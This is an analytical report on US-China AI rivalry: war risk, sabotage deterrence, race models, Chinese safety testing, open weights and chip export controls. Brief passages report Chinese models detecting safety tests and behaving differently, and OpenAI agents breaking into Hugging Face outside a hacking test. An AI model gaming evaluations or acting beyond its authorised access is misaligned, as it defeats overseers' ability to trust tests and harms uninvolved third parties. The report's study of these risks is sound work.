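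The early steps are well supported, since Chinese and American models can already break into poorly defended simulated networks. The evidence for the last step is much weaker, because years of real intrusions have not led to war between China and the United States. Mueller also notes that attacks small enough to hide may do only limited damage. A misread cyber operation therefore seems more likely to worsen an existing crisis than to start a war in peacetime.

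Widespread hacking might even discourage war. Military operations depend on many connected systems, and a commander who suspects a rival has tampered with some of them will be less confident in a plan of attack. Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides were about equally good at hacking. But if only one side could find every intruder in its own systems and also disable the other's communications, it might be more tempted to attack.

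### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is the executive who told Trump to win "the AI War". They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country seems close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals threaten to sabotage the project. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every country from trying.

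The threats escalate in steps. A government would start by spying on the project and could then sabotage it secretly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want rivals to know what the steps are and to see enough of each other's projects to avoid attacking by mistake.

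In the two-period model, such threats would work by stopping p2 from falling. If the declining state is confident that it can slow its rival's AI programme, it has less reason to fight now.

The proposal has met several objections. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war. And there is no obvious point at which to attack, because an AI project may become dangerous gradually, without an event as easy to recognise as a nuclear test.

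The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development, examines a similar arrangement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and rates the risk of war as high. Each project would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. This may be possible while training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but would become harder if developers learned to do the same training with fewer.

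Retaliation in kind might not deter sabotage either. A country that is behind in the AI race might accept damage to its own data centres if it did more harm to the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. To deter such sabotage, the leader would have to threaten something worse, which brings the two countries closer to war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They expect governments to threaten sabotage anyway, so they think it is better to make the threats predictable. This is a good reason to discuss limits on sabotage in advance, but it doesn't show that the threats would stop anyone. It is easy to imagine China and the United States spying on and secretly sabotaging each other, but a threat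 to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is much less believable, and the upper part of the escalation ladder depends on that threat.

### Could AI make crises safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her essay for a joint publication with colleagues that advanced AI could reduce the risk of war. She thinks the main danger is uncertainty about what a rival can do and how it will react. When one country strengthens its defences, others may not be able to tell whether it is preparing to attack, so they arm themselves too. She believes such uncertainty led to repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, including those over Berlin and Cuba.

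AI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions. Before ordering a blockade, for instance, a government could use it to estimate the economic damage, the political reaction in the other country and the chance of escalation. Rivals could build their own systems and agree on common assumptions and formats to make their forecasts easier to compare. Kreps does not expect them to share a single system.

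She therefore thinks it is safer to develop advanced AI quickly and fairly openly than to spend many years guessing what rivals have. Others would need to see test results or signs of how much compute a project used, but governments would not have to publish their models. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, much later than Anthropic does.

Openness is the weakest part of this argument. Kreps admits that a country revealing its progress could fall behind one that hides its own, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She suggests small steps that each side can check, such as tracking compute and energy use. Competition could also make developers less careful, which is why her co-author Miles Brundage thinks a fast race is dangerous in itself.

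It would also be hard to know whether the forecasts were reliable. A weather model improves because forecasters can check it against the weather every day, but crises between nuclear powers are rare and very different from one another. Fearon warns that leaders may be unable to tell a better forecast from a badly misleading one. If both governments relied on similar models, they could make the same mistake. Kreps wants armed forces to test such systems early and agree on what to do when the systems fail.

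Better information is most useful for preventing wars that begin with a misunderstanding. It might do less to prevent wars over a shift in power. In the two-period model, both sides know the exact probabilities, yet a declining state whose chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.5 still chooses to fight if the losses from fighting are small enough.

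## How competition could weaken safety

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals three months to catch up. If being first is worth a lot, each developer may skip some tests, even if all of them would prefer that everyone took more care. Researchers have built simple mathematical models that help show what makes such a race more dangerous.

### A model of the race

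*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and no other team finishes. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

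A team gains more by taking risks when µ is small, because skipping precautions then often changes who wins. This rarely happens when µ is large, since the teams usually differ too much in capability.

The teams also have a level of enmity, e. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

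Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own victory is worth s to it and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se by winning instead of losing. The expected benefit is therefore ε × se/µ. The cost is the extra risk ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the cost, which gives:

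s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is one half, so the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. With five teams and the same values of µ and e, safety falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

The safety levels teams choose depend on what they know about each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the second team has to choose a level just below s − Δ to overtake it. The second team will do so only if winning at that level is worth more to it than the leader's success, which is worth s(1 − e). The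 leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without losing the race. For a leader who is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1), that limit is only 0.2.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
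| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do. The exception is when µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

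Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In 2013 they thought AI researchers had almost no such information, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build advanced AI. Today evaluators regularly publish estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind American ones, so developers are much closer to knowing where every team stands.

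Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, are less pessimistic about information. In their model, states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. With some exceptions, they find it safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. The lower half of the table shows the same pattern. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

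The percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model assumes one race, one winner and one chance of disaster, while real developers release several AI systems a year and can learn from small accidents. But the model does show that the number of countries competing is a poor guide to the danger, because competition within countries also matters, both among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and among China's many developers.

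### When the country behind takes the risks

In Armstrong and colleagues' last case, the race is most dangerous when the leading teams are close. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states use a new technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks, and finds that a closer race is not always more dangerous. If two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. In that case, catching up reduces the shared risk.

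China, which lags the United States by roughly four to eight months, could be the kind of capable follower that takes such gambles. Its behaviour would depend on what its leaders and developers think is at stake. A developer that expects to copy each American advance within months has less reason to gamble than one that expects to lose for good.

The same model shows how safety research can backfire. Suppose a state can use a cautious version of a technology with a 5 per cent chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 20 per cent chance, and it chooses the cautious one. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 10 per cent. If that persuades the state to switch, the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 10 per cent. This is not a reason to stop the research, because once the state uses the powerful version, every further safety improvement lowers the risk.

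*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

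The researchers had predicted that people would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead.

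The evidence for the first pattern is fairly strong. The effect of being ahead or behind is less certain, because it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found both patterns only after their predictions had failed, so both need testing in a new experiment. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, if people do copy a rival's carelessness, one reckless release could lead other developers to take more risks.

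### What Chinese developers test and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the commitments very similar to those of developers elsewhere. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety*.

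According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such figures, but AI Frontiers also found in 2025 that no Chinese company had kept the promises it made in the international Seoul commitments. It described compliance in the rest of the world as patchy.

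Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. Private tests can still make a model safer, but they do little to reassure rivals, who may cut their own precautions if they think DeepSeek is being careless.

Tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, have a similar weakness. In July 2025 the institute released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Zhang and colleagues report that it rated two as high risk. But the institute hid the models' names in most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so customers could not avoid the worst ones. Its regular safety tests once covered topics such as whether a model seeks power, but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research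 Report* says the update for early 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

American evaluators have published more about individual Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Anthropic, which cites these figures, also mentions an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than the best American models did.

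These tests measure whether a model will help with harmful requests, not how useful its help would be. A weak model that agrees to everything may do less harm than a strong one that rarely agrees. The British and American tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills measured ability. A model is most worrying if it readily agrees to harmful requests and is also good at carrying them out.

Good results in a safety test can also be misleading. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could recognise a safety test and change their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on the laboratory's measure of this ability. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave much worse for its users.

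### The 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants developers to keep safety and capability in balance. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, they would stay close to the 45-degree line. A developer below the line has let capability grow faster than safety, while one far above it is holding back useful progress through caution. Zhou accepts short departures from the line but not a long period below it.

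Zhou assumes that precautions good enough for today's AI may not be enough for tomorrow's. The race model leaves this out, because in it the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, however capable its AI is. But capability and safety have no common unit, so changing the scale of either axis can put the same developer above or below Zhou's line. Developers need specific limits before they can use his idea.

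In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, proposed a framework with such limits. Zhang and colleagues explain that it has "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. Developers should add protections when a model approaches a yellow line, and may have to stop developing or releasing it if it crosses a red line. The framework covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. In early tests based on it, no recent frontier model crossed a red line. The framework is meant as an example, so it works only if developers choose to adopt it.

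Concordia also tracks the risks of models from both countries. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk scores rose over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply at first and later fell in some areas. So a Chinese organisation with no commercial reason to favour American models also found that some of the leading ones were safer.

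Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so different tests may explain part of the increase.

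The China Media Project says well-connected groups such as Concordia amplify Beijing's promises about safety, and it wants to judge China by visible failures instead. This is a fair warning about the promises, but a weaker reason to distrust Concordia's test results, because they often make Chinese models look bad.

Chinese officials and experts discuss the dangers of competition, but they don't treat every danger as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that one of the country's top seven officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a state-affiliated think tank accepts the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but gives it medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested had too few safeguards against use in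 cyberattacks.

### Is racing the cause?

American developers are also racing, both with China and with each other, yet their models do better than Chinese ones on refusal tests. Racing may lead developers in both countries to take less care than they otherwise would, but something else must explain much of the difference in test results.

Lack of money is probably one reason safety testing in China is limited. Chinese developers earn far less than the leading American ones, and safety tests cost money but attract few customers. The tests also require chips, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation, along with training and serving customers, among the activities that suffer from China's shortage of advanced chips. A developer with few chips has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one. American export controls may therefore unintentionally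 reduce safety testing in China.

But a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because ByteDance and Alibaba are rich. ByteDance's safety department was still new when Concordia AI reported on it in October 2026, although the company may already have had safety staff elsewhere. The problem also doesn't seem to be that nobody in Chinese companies cares, since Anthropic says a growing number of researchers there worry about safety. It adds that this has not yet led to practices as good as those in American companies.

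Customers give developers little reason to do more about safety. Chinese businesses want models that keep their own data safe and comply with the law, but they have much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack someone else. Chinese regulators have mostly checked what chatbots say, so developers have had more reason to work on political filters than on tests for dangerous abilities.

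Legal requirements do not explain why American developers published more in 2025. California's law requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks took effect only in January 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies worldwide had safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Competition had not stopped these companies from making plans, though making a plan is easier than delaying a release.

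Better records of safety testing would help show whether racing or a lack of money is the main problem. We would expect a developer to test less when a rival is about to release a model if the problem is mainly racing, and to test more after raising funds if it is mainly money. Few developers publish enough about their tests for anyone to check. Some signs suggest that Chinese companies can become more careful while competition remains fierce. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Kimi had restricted help with cyberattacks.

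### When the best-tested models fail

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, had an expert panel review eight companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index found critical gaps in risk management across the industry. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists models from five American companies and three Chinese ones.

The clearest example of an American failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test OpenAI was running of their hacking skills. OpenAI was operating the agents itself, and no criminal had bypassed their safeguards. The refusal rates and risk scores of Chinese models, by contrast, are evidence of what could happen, not of attacks that took place.

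A test that counts refused requests would not have revealed this danger, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. American models' better refusal rates are therefore weak evidence that their developers can control them as agents. A very capable agent can also do more damage when its developer makes a mistake, which is the danger Zhou's line is meant to represent. The break-in does not prove that competition made OpenAI careless, since a developer with no rivals could also set up a test badly.

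### Open models for attackers and defenders

Open-weight models make some safety problems harder to fix. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. If each attempt to misuse a closed model has an independent 8 per cent chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the company that runs the model may notice the attempts, ban the user and fix the weakness. The developer of an open model can do none of this for copies that run on other people's computers. The model's refusals may stop a casual user but will not stop a determined criminal, so the risk depends more on the model's abilities than on what it has been trained to refuse.

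Chinese leaders have so far accepted this risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably dangerous. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that he also warned about AI's progress in the same speech, and suggests that China may now need some limits on open models.

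Some of the American debate concerns a different risk, that companies using Chinese models will send their data to China. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, who argues that this risk depends on who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. This is a good answer to those companies, but it doesn't reduce the risk from criminals, who can also run the model on their own machines.

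Defenders benefit from open models too. After the break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse what the American agents had done. A company that investigates an attack this way can keep its records in-house. It also avoids the risk that an outside provider's filters will block the investigation as a suspected attack. Safety researchers can also study an open model without the developer's permission.

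Closed models can also give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a developer releases an equally capable open model to everyone at once, attackers can start looking for the same flaws on the same day as defenders. A staged release could let defenders use the model first and still make it available to everyone later.

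Open models trail closed ones by months, which already gives some defenders time to prepare. But Anthropic chooses its partners, and a hospital in a poor country is unlikely to be among them. The hospital may have to wait for an open model before it can check its own systems, and by then attackers can use that model too. Even when a software company fixes a flaw early, the hospital stays vulnerable until someone installs the update.

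## Chips, export controls and adoption

AI developers use chips to train new models, run finished models for customers and test research ideas. When chips are scarce, using more for one purpose leaves fewer for the others. If a company has 100,000 chips and needs 70,000 to serve its customers, it has 30,000 left for training and research. A popular new product would reduce that number further.

McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the compute needed to train a frontier model has grown by a factor of 4.2 every year since 2018. Better methods can reduce the need for chips, but Anthropic points out that researchers find those methods by running many experiments, which also require chips.

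An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with memory, which supplies the data. Training a model depends mostly on fast calculation, while writing an answer depends more on fast memory, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again and again. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the logic.

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after an NVIDIA chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates that China has about 2.8 million, or one for every 500 people. The researchers strongly doubt that this figure is very precise, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's whole AI industry.

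### What Washington restricts

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips that matched or outperformed NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020. China could respond by making its own chips, so the United States also restricts China's access to chipmaking machines. It has worked with the Netherlands and Japan in particular on these restrictions, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

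The most important of these machines print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, has to use older machines, so it fits about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. In December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its controls. It also extended them to more goods made outside the United States, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

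Companies can apply for a licence to export some chips, but the US government has repeatedly changed when it grants one. NVIDIA designed the H20, a weakened chip, for China to stay within the limits at the time. The H200 is about six times as powerful. The table combines reports from RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026), Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

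| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 |
| Mid-2025 | Washington allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 |
| January 2026 | Washington starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| March 2026 | NVIDIA restarts H200 production for Chinese orders |
| May 2026 | Ten Chinese companies have US approval for up to 75,000 H200s each, but none has received any |
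| August to October 2026 | NVIDIA sells China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips |
| November 2026 | NVIDIA stops these shipments |

The January rule limits the number of chips a company can ship to China to half the number it ships to American customers. Each chip also has to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff on it.

The chips also need Beijing's approval to enter China. By late 2025 Beijing had banned imports of the H20, and it has since restricted the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A congressional committee says Washington approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by CFR. Yet in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to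 enter the mainland, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. NVIDIA has not explained why it stopped shipping the H200 to China.

### How much Huawei can produce

Anthropic says Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures match the high estimate for Huawei in McGuire's December 2025 study, which multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it might make. The high estimate assumes Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's middle estimate assumes half as many.

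McGuire wants Washington to keep its controls, so a second study that used a different method is useful. Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei could build with the memory it could get. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter of NVIDIA's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip would have roughly a seventh of the computing power of an NVIDIA chip.

| Estimate | Comparison | 2026 | 2027 |
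|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high | Huawei with NVIDIA | 4% | 2% |
| McGuire, middle | Huawei with NVIDIA | Under 3% | 1% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei with NVIDIA | Under 4%, at most 6% | – |
| Institute for Progress | China with the United States | 1–2% | – |

The last row comes from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which also argues for strict controls. The other rows leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

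Huawei's output also depends heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory, and most of the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's until 2028.

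Anthropic also cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at 21 to 49 times, but it counts only chips produced in 2026 and assumes no exports or smuggling. Its range is wide because NVIDIA's newer chips can run much faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, a method developers had barely begun to use. The institute thinks the advantage could shrink to between about one and seven times if Washington allowed unlimited H200 exports. An elevenfold lead is therefore plausible, but it depends at least as much on Washington's decisions as on Huawei's.

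### Smuggling, renting and distillation

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The specific allegations it collected add up to almost 300,000, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. Most have not been proven in court. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The claim that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips comes from US officials and press reports.

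Engineers found physical evidence of another breach when they took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025. It contained logic dies made by TSMC, which US rules forbid from making such chips for Huawei. McGuire says TSMC produced nearly three million of these dies in 2023 and 2024. The same chip contained South Korean memory, but Huawei could have bought that before the December 2024 rule.

Renting chips abroad is easier to document because companies have done it openly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 advanced NVIDIA chips. In May 2026, Carnegie described such deals as legal. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's compute by more than 60 per cent. That figure is for potential rather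 than actual rentals.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power from restricted chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, so Tencent's Japanese contract is at least 20 times the limit. Companies that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Chip suppliers must also find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

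The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The department claims its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously told companies the opposite and had asked Congress for the power to regulate rentals. As of May, the House had passed a bill granting that power by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it.

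Distillation does not require smuggled chips. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models, and OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice. These companies can see suspicious accounts on their own systems, but outsiders can't check the evidence, and all three compete with the developers they accuse. Anthropic also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut, which supports the claim that it happens. This evidence doesn't establish how many months of progress distillation has given Chinese developers. Distillation may not be clearly illegal, since Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that it is.

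### Would a longer lead make AI safer?

Anthropic wants to close these routes so that the American lead grows from several months to 12–24 months. It said in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued and China followed the same path L months behind, American models could complete tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as Chinese models could.

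If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every four months, a 12-month lead means tasks eight times as long, and a 24-month lead means tasks 64 times as long. With a 24-month American lead, if the best Chinese model could do a task that takes a person one working day, the best American model could do one that takes 64 working days, or about three months. The two countries would have very different tools, although the American model wouldn't necessarily be 64 times as useful or as dangerous.

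A long lead also makes it easier to slow down, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued. A developer that is four months ahead and spends six months on safety work ends up two months behind. With a 24-month lead, it would still be 18 months ahead, and its AI could complete tasks about 23 times as long as its rival's could.

American developers' conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether they would use a longer lead this way. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave some defenders a head start, which they would not have had if a Chinese company had already released an equally capable open model. But OpenAI did not properly contain the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, even though American developers were already months ahead of Chinese ones.

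A lead over China also gives an American developer no extra time against its American competitors. Even if every Chinese company stopped work for two years, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still rush to release models before one another. They would need a law or an agreement among themselves to slow down together.

Washington was willing to sell China chips that could shorten the US lead in return for a 25 per cent charge, so it has not treated the lead mainly as time to work on safety either. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The lead has survived partly because Beijing has let in far fewer.

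### The case against the controls

Critics say the controls encourage China to build the industry that Washington fears. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the 2022 ban destroyed Chinese developers' trust in American chips and gave them reason to look for alternatives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* warns that American companies could lose the high end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese ones. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls. Both arguments can be true, since Beijing wanted Chinese chips anyway, but private companies that had been happy with NVIDIA's may have begun to want Chinese ones only after the ban.

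The H200 sales tested whether relaxing the controls would reverse this. Some American officials hoped that the sales would slow China's push for self-sufficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing instead kept most of the chips out. Its reluctance even when Washington offered better chips also counts against McGuire's view that its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain them.

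So far, self-sufficiency has not brought Huawei close to NVIDIA. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, which would be rapid progress for China. But over the same period it expects the computing power NVIDIA gets from each gigabyte to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times Huawei's. Multiplied together, these advantages would leave Huawei producing about 1 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2028. The critics' argument is stronger for the 2030s, when China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines.

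Controls on other countries could also backfire. The November rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that such measures would do little except isolate American companies. A data centre in Malaysia that can't get NVIDIA chips might buy Chinese ones instead. Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, so this risk is greater in later years.

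The damage to relations with Beijing is more immediate. After Washington announced the rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China could again restrict exports of rare earths or of metals such as gallium and germanium. Each new control also gives Chinese leaders a reason to doubt that Washington wants to cooperate on safety.

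If export controls work too well, they could make war more likely, because Beijing might fear a permanent shift in power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* casts doubt on whether the United States can lock in a lasting lead, but Chinese leaders could still be alarmed if they believed it was about to do so.

### Inventing AI or putting it to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. Ding argues that a country gains most when it spreads such a technology through its whole economy, and that this usually takes decades.

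In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most exciting new industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in consumer electronics and some types of chip, but American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding thinks the deciding factor in such cases is often the supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a particular factory or office, rather than a few brilliant inventors.

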